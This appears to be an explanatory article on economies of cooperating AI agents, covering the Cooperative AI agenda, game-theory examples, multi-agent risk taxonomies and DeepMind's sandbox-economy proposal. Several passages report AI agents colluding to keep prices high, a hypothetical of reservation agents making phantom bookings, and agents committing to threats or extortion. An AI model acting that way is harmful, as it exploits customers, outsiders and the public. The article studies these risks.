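# Optimistic models of cooperative AI agent communities and their assumptions

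## What an economy of AI agents is and why some expect it to help people

An economy of AI agents is a set of markets in which AI systems buy, sell and bargain with one another, mostly on behalf of people and companies. Computer scientists outlined such markets decades before anyone could build them, and economists and researchers at AI companies have since taken up the idea. Some of them expect these markets to make people considerably better off. They predict that goods would go to those who value them most, neighbours would settle disputes by paying one another instead of seeking bans, and large groups would reach agreements that are now too tedious to negotiate.

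An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, a system that compares hotels, picks one and pays for it is an agent, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about hotels. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives two early commercial examples, both from OpenAI: Operator, which used a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and Codex, which carried out multi-step software engineering tasks.

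### Two agents and one hotel room

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives an example of how such a market might work. Two people want a holiday on the same dates, and their agents, A and B, both try to book the same room through a third agent, C. Each agent knows a good deal about its traveller, including whether they care most about the beach or public transport and whether they need a gym. Each agent also has other errands to complete. A and B can bid against each other, or one can give way in return for payment. In the example, A gives way and B pays it in a currency made for agents, which A can spend on another request that matters more to its traveller.

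Suppose, using invented numbers, that A already holds the room, and that having it instead of the next-best hotel is worth €30 to A's principal and €80 to B's. If B pays €50, A's principal gains €20 (50 minus 30) and B's gains €30 (80 minus 50). The total gain of €50 is the difference between the two valuations, and the price only determines how the two principals split it. Any price between €30 and €80 leaves both better off, so the agents share an interest in making a deal, but their interests conflict over the price.

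This fits the definition of cooperation in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) as behaviour by which several parties jointly improve their welfare. Behaviour can meet this definition even if it harms others. If A and B agreed not to bid against each other for the room, they would also jointly benefit, but the hotel would lose whatever they saved. Cooperation that harms the agents' own principals, other market participants or the public is collusion.

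The example assumes that A knows what its principal would give up for €50. Hadfield and Koh liken this difficulty to one economists know from contracts, because an agent's instructions, like a contract, cannot cover every contingency. Developers also shape today's agents by training rather than by writing out their goals line by line, so they cannot be certain which goal an agent is pursuing. AI researchers call this the alignment problem.

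The example also needs a rule for deciding who gets the room, and no general-purpose rules for this exist yet for agents. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) sorts the new technical standards by the question each one answers. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent reach a resource, x402 lets it pay, and ERC-8004 covers its identity and past behaviour. The paper lists the question of who gets a resource that many agents want as "Not yet answered".

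### When many agents make a society

A transaction among A, B and C hardly makes them a community. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four properties that a population of agents must have to count as a society, and for each property it describes a system that falls short.

The first item on their list is individualised objectives, which means that each agent pursues its own interests, or those of its user, independently of any goal of the system as a whole. Agents can qualify even if they all want the same thing, as a thousand profit-seeking traders do, because each would pursue its own profit against the others. A coding team of planner, executor and reviewer agents does not qualify, because its members have different jobs but exist only to serve the common product.

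Rules and governance determine which actions an agent may take, what it can see, how disputes are resolved and what happens after a violation. Agents on the open internet that deal with each other through improvised channels may interact constantly and still lack such rules and governance.

Lee and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean that the agents make most of the decisions, even if a user sets the broad goal. They therefore exclude trading algorithms on financial exchanges. Those programs carry out strategies that people wrote in advance, so any society on the exchanges consists of trading firms.

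Finally, scale and complexity require a large population of agents that keep interacting, with results that no one could predict from the individual agents. Two or three agents negotiating a price are too few. Commercial chatbots serve enormous numbers of people, but they don't qualify either because they form no lasting relationships with one another.

No agent society exists yet under this definition, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has many agents, but outsiders cannot tell from its public posts how much the agents decide for themselves and how much their users prompt them. One simulation reached 10,000 agents but gave them cooperative aims. Market experiments do give agents rival aims, but often include only two agents. Evidence about agent economies therefore comes from systems with only some of the four properties, so any single result should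 be interpreted with care. The definition is also stricter than an economist needs, because trading algorithms move prices even if they don't form a society.

### Why agents that would gain from cooperating may not cooperate

Dafoe and colleagues place situations on a scale from pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps the other, to pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Most situations fall in between and involve mixed motives. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the possible outcomes from best to worst, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. This supports the modestly optimistic view that parties usually have something to cooperate about, but it does not show that they will manage to cooperate.

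The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of how they fail. Suppose A has agreed to release the room and B to send the money at the same moment, and neither can check on the other first. Each can deliver or hold back. The table shows the outcomes in points, a conventional scale, rather than in the euros used above.

| | B delivers | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A delivers | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
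| A holds back | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Game theorists call delivering "cooperating" and holding back "defecting". The 5 is the temptation to defect, and the 0 is the sucker's payoff, which goes to a party that delivers and gets nothing in return. If B delivers, A gets 3 for delivering and 5 for holding back. If B holds back, A gets 0 for delivering and 1 for holding back. A does better by holding back in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore hold back and get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had delivered.

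Neither agent has made an error, so more intelligent agents would not necessarily do better. Changing the payoffs would help. If a third party took more than 2 points from anyone who held back, the payoff for holding back would fall from 5 to below 3 against an agent that delivered, and to below 0 against one that also held back. Delivering would then be the better choice whatever the other agent did. Expecting to deal with the same partner again can have a similar effect. Hadfield and Koh also mention that an agent, unlike a human negotiator, could make its choice depend on the other agent's source code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that mutual cooperation can then be stable even in a single round. It is unclear whether competing companies would let each other's agents read that code.

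Outsiders do not always benefit when the parties escape the dilemma. Two sellers who want to keep prices high face the same dilemma, since each gains by undercutting the other. Their customers are better off when the sellers fail to cooperate.

### Transaction costs and cheaper bargaining

Much of the optimism about agents rests on the idea that they could reduce a simpler obstacle to cooperation, transaction costs. These are the costs of finding a partner, negotiating terms and enforcing the deal. In the hotel example, the trade creates €50 of value. Two human strangers would have to find each other, agree on a price and trust that the money would arrive. If the time and risk came to €60, they would not trade. If their agents could do the same work for €1, the trade would go through and leave a gain of €49. Lower transaction costs matter most for small trades, because a fixed cost that hardly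 affects the sale of a house rules out any trade worth only a few euros.

The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were easy enough. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier applies this idea to AI. He writes that governments impose uniform rules on noise, traffic and emissions largely because millions of people cannot find one another, state exact terms and hold each other to them. If AI agents did this work in the background, they would remove part of the reason for uniform rules.

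The saving can also take a less ambitious form. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), by a group mostly at Microsoft Research, uses the example of hiring a caterer. An agent makes searching easier if it does a check the customer would otherwise have to make by telephone. If it also catches a mismatch before the food is served, it makes the search more informative. The paper also warns that encounters in a market are not isolated, so a saving in each one does not determine the effect on the whole market. This warning applies to the hotel example too.

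In *The Coasean Singularity*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to cut the costs of search, communication and contracting dramatically. They also expect new frictions, such as congestion and deliberately confusing prices, and treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. Hadfield and Koh argue that lower frictions bring real markets closer to the ideal market of economic theory, in which nobody can gain any more without someone else losing. But they warn that if many agents misjudge people's wants in the same direction when they buy things, prices may stop reflecting those wants.

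### Where the idea comes from

Proposals for software that trades go back decades. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) called their version "agoric", after the agora, the Greek meeting and market place. They wanted a way to divide processor time and memory in large computer networks where programs serve different owners. Operating systems did this with fixed central rules, which Miller and Drexler thought would become grossly inefficient as networks grew.

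In their design, whoever owns a machine charges programs for storage and processing. Each program passes the cost on to the programs or people it serves and may add a royalty, so the final user pays for everything used along the way. Programs bid for processor time at auction and pay rent for memory, and the system evicts a program once nobody will pay to keep it. Each program only has to check that its product sells for more than its inputs cost. It doesn't need to understand the whole network, because prices already carry information about what everyone else wants. Simple programs that could not bargain for themselves would delegate the task to more sophisticated "business agents", a role close to the one people now imagine for AI agents.

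Miller and Drexler had some evidence that traders need not be clever. In laboratory markets where buyers and sellers both post offers, prices quickly reached the theoretically optimal level, though the participants knew nothing of one another's preferences. Spencer Star had obtained similar efficiency from software traders with simple decision rules. However, Miller and Drexler did not think that everything should be for sale, because for small enough transactions the accounting would outweigh the benefit of trading. They expected computational markets to consist, like human ones, of "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

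Two features made their setting unusually favourable. A computer can make a rule physically binding, so a program without the right to a block of memory cannot use it, whereas a court can only punish a theft after the fact. Activity inside a computer also need not pollute or otherwise affect programs that have not consented to it. An agent that books hotel rooms has neither advantage, because it can break a promise and its dealings affect other travellers.

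Three decades later, Drexler (2019) returned to related themes in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. In this model, general capability belongs to a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, and one of those services develops new ones. Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when it has produced the text and does not require long-range plans. Agents are one class of product among many in this model, whereas earlier writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, had usually pictured a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to pursue them better. Drexler did not present the model as inherently safe, and he warned that such services could empower bad actors or help someone build a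 dangerous agent.

His report is more about the form advanced AI will take than about markets, but later writers share its expectation that there will be many specialised systems instead of one general mind. Krier argues that because running a very general model on every small task is expensive, companies will compress and specialise their models for particular uses, even if many of these are derived from the same few base models. The agents he describes are still less bounded than a translation service, because they have a standing mandate from a person, a detailed model of that person's wishes and, in many cases, money to spend.

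### Four optimistic versions and their assumptions

Four versions of the optimistic case have developed from these ideas. In their Cooperative AI agenda, Dafoe and colleagues call for research into the skills and institutions that would let people and machines find joint gains. Tomašev and colleagues propose "sandbox economies", which are markets for agents with a boundary around them. They treat the boundary's permeability, meaning how far events on one side affect the other, as something to design. Krier imagines everyone having a personal agent that bargains over matters governments now settle by rule, such as noise, traffic and new buildings. In the fourth version, agents have goals of their own, and people could live alongside them by trading under a common body of law.

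These versions rely to differing degrees on five assumptions: agents serve the people they represent, the agents' dealings produce real gains, people can oversee the agents, the agent economy can stay partly separate from the human one, and someone enforces the rules.

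## The Cooperative AI research agenda

In 2020 most AI research aimed to make individual systems more capable. Dafoe and colleagues argued that researchers should also work on "social intelligence", meaning the ability of groups to cooperate on the problems they face. They named the proposed field Cooperative AI.

Cooperation problems range from small to global. A driver who wants to cross several lanes needs other drivers to make room, and governments preparing for a pandemic need one another to share outbreak data and to keep supplies moving during it. Dafoe and colleagues put the economic damage from COVID-19 in the tens of trillions of dollars and attribute the world's poor preparation partly to failures of cooperation. They expect AI to help with such problems. Translation software lets people make deals without a shared language, agents can negotiate for their principals, and algorithms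 can work out better rules, such as a congestion charge that keeps traffic moving.

### Why it needed research of its own

The best-known successes of machine learning in multiplayer games came in chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side can win only if the other loses. Dafoe and colleagues estimated how much research focused on such games by sorting papers by keyword and counting citations. Around 10–15% of the multi-agent research cited by machine learning papers dealt with purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% of that cited by economics papers. Keywords are a rough guide, but the gap is large. Researchers had good reason to like these games, because a computer can efficiently calculate a strategy that guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. But the players have no shared interests, so agents can't learn to cooperate by playing them.

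Dafoe and several co-authors made the case again in *Cooperative AI*, a 2021 *Nature* comment from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The comment contrasts self-driving cars' growing skill in the physical world with their clumsiness around pedestrians and other cars. According to the University of Waterloo, where co-author Kate Larson is a professor, they believe that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. They also had a reason to start early, since cooperation depends on shared vocabularies, conventions and protocols, and a bad convention is hard to replace once many systems rely on it.

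### Common, mixed and conflicting interests

Where a situation falls on the scale from common interest to pure conflict also determines what can go wrong. Two drivers who meet in a narrow lane have purely common interests if neither cares which side they pass on. They only need to choose compatible moves, and each can trust the other's signals because neither gains from lying.

When motives are mixed, problems of trust, deception and commitment arise even when a deal would benefit both sides. For example, a buyer and a seller each have a reason to misstate the price they would accept, and either might break the agreement later.

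When two parties' interests conflict completely, no deal can benefit both, and each should ignore any message the other wants to send. Such situations are easily changed, however. Payments can create a shared interest, as they did for the two travellers who wanted the same hotel room. Adding a third party also makes cooperation possible, since two of the three can combine against the other. Cooperation is therefore possible in more situations, but this doesn't make it more benign.

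Dafoe and colleagues group the abilities that cooperation requires under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They use small games to show how a deal can fail when one of these is missing.

### Understanding

An agent needs to predict what others will do, which often requires knowing what they want. Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, each choose between problems C and D. Ben prefers C whatever Ana does. Ana only cares about working with Ben. If both choose C, each gets 1 point. If both choose D, Ana gets 1 and Ben gets 0. If Ana chooses C and Ben chooses D, Ana loses 0.1. If Ana chooses D and Ben chooses C, Ana gets 0 and Ben gets 0.5.

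If Ana doesn't know what Ben wants and thinks he is equally likely to choose C or D, she expects 0.45 points from C and 0.5 from D. She picks D, Ben picks C, and they miss an outcome that was best for both. This can happen even if neither is selfish or dishonest, because Ana doesn't know what Ben wants.

AI researchers have developed methods for learning people's preferences from their choices, demonstrations and corrections. This is difficult because people often cannot state their preferences completely and may not be fully aware of them. In a negotiation, they may also have reason to hide them.

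Understanding can also do harm, because an agent that knows what another party wants also knows where that party is vulnerable. More foresight can also destroy cooperation. If two parties know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so players who cannot think that far ahead may do better.

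### Communication

Sometimes the parties know what everyone wants and still fail to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 point each if both go after a stag. A hunter who tries it alone loses 1.2, and one who goes after a hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Both would prefer to hunt the stag together, but with these payoffs each should try only if the chance that the other will join is above about 55%. Two cautious hunters may therefore settle for hares.

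A short conversation solves the coordination problem in a stag hunt. If one hunter announces "stag" and the other believes it, the other's best response is to hunt the stag too, so the first hunter also does best by hunting it. The hunters need what linguists call common ground, a shared background that lets each interpret the other's words. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues thought that building common ground between people and machines was perhaps the greatest challenge in this area. Developers have since overcome much of this challenge with large language models, although they weren't training the models specifically for cooperation.

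Communication is less reliable when interests conflict, because a party that would gain from lying has no easy way to prove it is honest. One remedy is a signal that is too hard to fake, such as a good grade in a hard course. Another is cryptography, which can let the owner of some data permit one use of it while keeping it otherwise private, so that researchers can study health records without reading them. These tools matter for agents that bargain, because an agent may have to reveal something about its principal to find a deal but loses its bargaining position if it reveals everything.

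To communicate well under mixed motives, an agent has to learn which messages others find honest and how to recognise deception, and both skills would also help it deceive others.

### Commitment

Dafoe and colleagues give an everyday example of a promise that nobody can make. A driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the cars behind. The driver would gladly let them pass, but one of them might take the space. Everyone understands the situation and could talk about it, yet the queue stays stuck because no driver can guarantee not to take the space.

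The game of Chicken shows both the value and the danger of being able to make binding commitments. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 0.5, B gets 1.5 |
| A goes straight | A gets 1.5, B gets 0.5 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If A visibly throws away the steering wheel, B's best response is to swerve, because 0.5 is better than 0. A's commitment prevents a crash, but it leaves B half a point worse off than if both had swerved, which is how a threat works. If both drivers throw away their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

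A conditional commitment can be more useful than an unconditional one. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that could bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates would remove the other's reason to cheat. Such promises are hard to make alone because they bind the agent to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. People usually make them jointly, through contracts. Dafoe and colleagues also discuss reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, and hardware or software that carries out an agreement automatically.

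### Institutions

Dafoe and colleagues use "institutions" broadly to mean the rules that structure behaviour, including conventions such as driving on the right, norms that people uphold through disapproval, and formal systems such as courts and auctions. Institutions can supply what the parties lack on their own.

One way they do this is by linking separate encounters. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma over the hotel room, suppose the same two agents have a 90% chance of meeting again after every deal, and each stops delivering for good once the other cheats. An agent that always delivers gets 3 points per meeting, for an expected total of 30. One that cheats at the first meeting gets 5 points and then 1 per meeting, for an expected total of 14. Cheating earns more points only if the chance of another meeting is below 50%. Reputation systems extend this logic to strangers, because an agent's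 next partner can find out that it cheated the last one.

Institutions can also reward honesty. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If one traveller values a room at €80 and another at €30, and both bid honestly, the first wins and pays €30. Bidding less than €80 could lose the first traveller the room but would not lower the price, so they have no reason to lie. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design, and it has limits. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule other than dictatorship can generally satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements.

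Someone who can design institutions well can also design them to secure obedience or to favour a few. Dafoe and colleagues worry that institutions designed with the help of machine learning may be too complicated for people to follow, even if they perform better than existing ones. People may trust elections partly because they are simple.

### The downsides that the authors concede

Dafoe and colleagues accept that cooperation can hurt outsiders. Cryptocurrencies and the reputation systems on illegal online markets help criminals trust one another, and pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices high without explicit agreement. They also admit that they cannot cleanly separate cooperation from coercion. A legal contract works because each side accepts punishment if it breaks the terms, and rivalry between groups has been one of the strongest reasons people have learned to cooperate within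 them.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" hypothesizes that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability will, on balance, make people better off. It argues that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out, as when two chess players train equally hard and stay evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. It also points to history, in which larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones.

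The argument that coercive advantages cancel out depends on the gains being widely shared. If one company's agents bargain much better than everyone else's, the company keeps its coercive advantage. Equal strength is not always reassuring either. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a related research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable. Dafoe and colleagues answer this kind of worry by pointing to nuclear deterrence, but that is a single case in which the worst outcome has not happened so far. The historical record also shows which groups survived but gives little evidence of what others lost through their success.

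Dafoe and colleagues treat the hypothesis as something to investigate. They suggest giving priority to abilities that favour cooperation over coercion. For example, contracts may be safer than tools that let one party bind itself alone, because contracts need everyone's consent, while a party could use such a tool to commit to a threat.

### The turn to multi-agent risks

Five years later, the emphasis had shifted to risk. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classified the ways groups of AI agents could go wrong. Its contributors included Krier and Hadfield, as well as Hughes, Leibo and Larson, who had also worked on the 2020 agenda, so the warning came largely from people who see promise in cooperating agents.

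They distinguish three failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. The table gives simple examples.

| Failure | Agents' goals | Do people want cooperation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two cars trying to avoid a crash move to the same side |
| Conflict | Different | Yes | Two agents each break a deal that would have helped both |
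| Collusion | Usually competing | No | Two bidders agree to keep the price down |

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better communication would help the cars, but it would also help the bidders collude. An agent economy needs all three remedies at once, often from the same agents, which have to cooperate with a customer and compete with a rival on the same day.

Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning every agent with its own principal would not prevent conflict, because principals have different interests. If two companies are in a bitter dispute, perfectly loyal agents may just pursue it more efficiently. They also list seven risk factors. Some are familiar obstacles to bargaining, such as private information and the difficulty of making credible promises. Others arise when many agents interact. An error that would be harmless from a single agent may spread through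 a network, and agents that adapt to one another may set off feedback loops.

The treatment of commitment shows how much the agenda had changed by 2025. In 2020, commitment was mainly an ability for researchers to develop. The 2025 report also links this ability to extortion and to rigid or mistaken commitments, and lists limits on agents' power to commit among the possible remedies. Hammond and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of these failures are, and say that researchers need new methods to do so because developers still test AI systems in isolation.

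### Cooperation as a choice among equilibria

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, poses a more fundamental challenge. Solipsism is the philosophical view that only one's own mind is certain to exist. Trivedi and colleagues apply the word to the usual way of building AI, in which developers train a system on a fixed collection of text, improve it against a fixed model of what people like, and test it on fixed questions. Unlike the text, model and questions, the people, companies and other AI systems it meets after release react when it gets better.

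Their main example takes place on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems have learned to secure tables for their users by making phantom bookings, which are not meant to be used. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms respond to the apparent demand by raising prices, even for tables that do not exist. Although every system has done exactly what its designers asked, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot eat out.

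An example with invented numbers illustrates the developers' mistake. Suppose that in past data an agent that made one booking got its user a table on 70% of evenings, while an agent that made three got one on 95%. Training favours three bookings, and a test on past data confirms the 95%. After release, restaurants start to overbook and the success rate drops to 60%. This drop of 35 percentage points is what Trivedi and colleagues call the train-test-deploy gap. Users are also worse off than they were when agents made one booking.

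The gap is caused by endogenous non-stationarity, which means that the system's own release changes its environment. In the usual mathematical model of a learning agent, *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s′*. Training treats *P* as fixed, but once others respond to the agent's strategy π, the probability depends on that strategy and becomes *P*<sub>π</sub>(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The gap is then *J*<sub>train</sub>(π) − *J*<sub>deploy</sub>(π), the agent's average total reward under the training conditions minus its average total reward under the conditions after release.

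Trivedi and colleagues also argue that a strategy can undermine itself, because changing it has both a direct effect and an indirect effect through other people's responses. In the example, extra bookings directly add 25 points to the success rate, but the restaurants' response removes 35, for a net loss of 10. More training in the same direction would lower the success rate further, even as results on past data kept improving.

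The proof requires that the responses harm the agent that provoked them and that this harm outweigh the agent's direct gain. Both conditions are plausible when the agent exploits someone, but much less so when interests overlap, because people may adapt in ways that help the agent. For example, pedestrians who learn how a self-driving car signals will make its job easier. The argument therefore applies to exploitation but not to every kind of capable behaviour.

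Trivedi and colleagues therefore define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that no party can improve on by changing its own behaviour alone. Many situations have several equilibria, and some are much better for people than others. In the Stag Hunt, for example, one equilibrium is for both players to hunt the stag, and another is for both to hunt hares. Trivedi and colleagues reject the idea that cooperation is a skill that developers can build into one system and then scale up, because the outcome depends on everyone's behaviour.

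The restaurant example shows why rules matter in this process. If the evening happened only once, each service making one honest booking would not be an equilibrium, because any service could gain by making phantom bookings. If the same services returned every week and restaurants could identify and refuse those that misbehaved, honest booking could be an equilibrium. So part of the process is changing the game, which is what Dafoe and colleagues mean by building institutions.

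The distinction between a process and a skill is not very sharp. An agent that can communicate and keep promises gives its society a better chance of reaching a good equilibrium, and developers can train agents to do both. Trivedi and colleagues themselves propose tests in which the other parties adapt to the system, and a system would presumably need certain abilities to do well on them. Their case is strongest on measurement, because a developer cannot predict from a high score against unchanging partners what will happen when partners change. They accept that no existing test meets all their requirements, which include partners that adapt strategically and scores that researchers can compare across systems.

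Trivedi and colleagues offer two replies to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system could simply predict how everyone will respond. The first is that prediction has limits, because the release of a new system creates conditions that no past data contain, and because people respond to predictions. For example, when traders learn that a price will rise tomorrow, they buy today. These limits are real, but useful prediction is still possible. A road planner can foresee that a new road will attract traffic without knowing who will drive on it. The second reply is the political argument that people in an open society are entitled to take part in and contest decisions that affect them, even if a machine has predicted the outcome correctly. This reply is more durable because it does not depend on how good the predictions are.

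### Does competition breed cooperation?

Some critics think no special research is necessary. They expect users to abandon agents that cheat or cause trouble, regulators to ban the worst, and cooperative agents to win the market. Evolution and commerce have both produced a great deal of cooperation through this kind of selection.

Trivedi and colleagues agree that evolution and markets have produced cooperation under certain conditions. Evolution needs repeated encounters between partners who can recognise each other, some form of reputation or punishment, and enough time for bad strategies to die out before they do too much damage. Markets need clear rights, low transaction costs and manageable side effects. In their view, AI agents often don't meet these conditions. Many deals are anonymous, and a developer can escape an agent's bad reputation by retraining it or releasing it under another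 name.

They also cite experiments in which AI sellers came to charge high prices without instructions to collude. This evidence supports their position but also complicates it, because the sellers did learn to cooperate under competition, in the sense that they raised their joint profits at their customers' expense. Competition can therefore produce cooperation between agents, but it does not select for the kind that benefits the public.

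Trivedi and colleagues count one study as evidence against their view, because cooperation emerged among its language model agents when groups of them competed. They reply that the study used repeated games with fixed rules and identifiable partners, so the conditions that favour cooperation were present from the start.

This reply refutes the view that competition works unaided, but it does not show that the conditions cannot be met. Optimists expect agents to reduce transaction costs, and technical standards for agents' identity and past behaviour already exist. If institutions make agents identifiable and hold someone responsible for harm to outsiders, competition could achieve much of what its defenders expect. The disagreement is then about whether people will build those institutions in time.

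### One system or many?

Other critics, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would prefer a single well-aligned system to many agents. Multiple agents can race to the bottom, collude or reach deadlock, and each additional agent gives overseers more to monitor. Developers might be able to offer guarantees about one system that nobody could offer about an ecosystem of them.

Trivedi and colleagues reply that the comparison is unfair because it sets a good version of one option against a bad version of the other. A single system would still act among people, institutions and simpler algorithms, all of which would adapt to it. This is a good answer to the claim that one system avoids the problems of interaction, but a crowd of agents would also have to deal with people and institutions, as well as with one another. The reply therefore shows that a single system has a problem its supporters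 overlook, but not which option has the bigger problem. It is also weaker if the single system is so powerful that nobody's response can make much difference. In that case, the argument that people have a right to take part in decisions is stronger than the one about adaptation.

They also argue that one system is a single point of failure. If its alignment is subtly wrong, nothing else is there to catch the mistake, whereas ecosystems and the internet can survive the loss of some of their parts. But having many agents provides a backup only if they fail independently, and AI agents may not. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar agents as a risk, and a thousand agents adapted from one base model could all share the same flaw.

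Trivedi and colleagues argue last that societies already know how to govern many competing actors, through regulation, reputation and market design. But elsewhere in the paper they argue that existing institutions will not suffice, because a capable AI system can look for gaps in the rules faster than regulators can close them. The two claims are compatible only if new institutions can keep up. The paper shows that aligning a single system does not by itself ensure safety, but it does not establish that many systems would be safer.

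### What the agenda takes as given and what it leaves open

Cooperative AI takes the fundamental preferences of agents as given. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" coordination, between a person and the machine that serves them, from "horizontal" coordination, between several principals. They focus on the horizontal problem and leave most of the vertical one to alignment researchers. If a hotel-booking agent bargained well for something its traveller did not want, that would be an alignment failure, and better bargaining would not fix it. The agenda's benefits to ordinary people therefore depend on progress in alignment.

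Trivedi and colleagues question whether preferences can serve as a fixed starting point. People's preferences change as they use a technology, so a system that satisfies the preferences it observes may have helped to create them. If so, an increase in joint welfare is harder to interpret, because the measure has changed along with the outcome.

The agenda assumes much less about institutions. Dafoe and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions is a harder and more important problem than cooperating under existing rules, and they do not claim that suitable institutions exist. But they sometimes adopt the viewpoint of a social planner who wants to improve a whole population's welfare, without addressing how the planner would get the power or the motive to do so.

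They list much of the rest as open research. Nobody yet knows how mixed groups of people and machines will create and enforce norms, or whether the standards theorists use to judge voting rules among people also suit such groups. Hammond and colleagues also ask who should be liable when several agents cause a harm that none would have caused alone.

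## Sandbox economies: the Google DeepMind proposal

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, published in September 2025, Tomašev and colleagues propose that people design markets for AI agents before such markets form on their own. The designers would decide how closely an agent market connects to the human economy, how it shares out scarce resources, and which public problems it works on. All seven authors work at Google DeepMind, though they state that the paper's views are not necessarily those of their employers.

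The Google DeepMind researchers assume that, unless something changes, a vast agent economy will develop by accident, with few barriers between it and the human one. They warn that it could be unstable and very unequal. They are optimistic about what good design could achieve, but they do not predict that agent markets will turn out well. *Summary of a new DeepMind paper* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls this design task perhaps the most important mechanism design problem facing economists.

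### Two axes and four kinds of agent economy

In computing, a sandbox is a closed-off space where a program can run without damaging anything outside. Tomašev and colleagues use the word more loosely, since their sandbox economy may have almost no boundary. They chose the name to reflect what they want such an economy to become.

The Google DeepMind proposal classifies agent economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if someone built it for a purpose and chose its rules, and emergent if it arose unplanned as people adopted agents. Its permeability is how much it and the wider economy affect each other. For example, agents might bid up the price of electricity for households, or a government might tax data centres and make the agents' work more expensive. The table gives an example of each combination of origin and permeability.

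| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Shopping agents spread and buy from ordinary businesses with ordinary money | Agents on a private network start swapping processing time that they cannot sell to anyone outside |
| Intentional | A city sets up a market in which agents schedule its delivery vehicles | A regulator makes agents trade with play money before it allows them into real markets |

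Tomašev and colleagues think that higher-risk sectors may require a sealed test of this kind, while low-risk sectors may not. They discuss unplanned separation less, but suggest that practical difficulties in transactions between people and AI systems could cause some.

Most real cases would fall between the columns. An agent economy with no connection to the human one would be useless because nobody outside could benefit from it. An emergent economy with no barriers would just be agents taking part in the existing economy. There would be no sandbox in that case, and the word would only be a reminder that people could have built a boundary.

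This is roughly the outcome that Tomašev and colleagues expect by default. Companies and households adopt agents for their own reasons, and none of them controls how permeable the whole economy becomes. One danger is that a crash among agents could spread to human markets. Another is inequality. Tomašev and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users, and they expect agents to negotiate far more often than people do, so small advantages add up. An agent that gets 50 cents more per deal earns its user an extra €5,000 over ten thousand deals, which the user can spend on a still better agent.

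Designing the boundary is difficult even for someone with the power to do it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a "leakage problem" in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a follow-up that Krier co-wrote. An agent market has economic value because agents can affect the real world, but every channel through which they do so can also carry harm. They recommend a partly open market in which people define, monitor and control each channel, starting with narrow uses. They do not claim to know which level of permeability is both safe and useful.

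### How credit would travel back along a chain of agents

Tomašev and colleagues want agents inside the sandbox to earn money by being useful. In a market, people improve their products partly because customers pay whoever makes a better one. It is harder to pay the right agents when a customer deals with one agent and several others did most of the work.

In an example from the follow-up paper, a user asks agent A for a financial report. A gets agent B to search for news and company filings, agent C to extract figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D to calculate the trends. A then writes the summary. The user sees only A, but A's report depends on D's calculations, which depend on C's figures, which depend on B's search. Tomašev and colleagues want credit to run back along this chain and to reflect how useful each contribution was, so that an agent does not earn much just for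 taking part.

The simplest way to do this is for each agent to buy what it needs. Suppose the user pays A 100 credits, A pays D 60, D pays C 40, and C pays B 15. A then keeps 40, D 20, C 25 and B 15. If B's searches are poor, C can hire another agent. This resembles Miller and Drexler's 1988 design, in which each program passed its costs on to whoever used its work.

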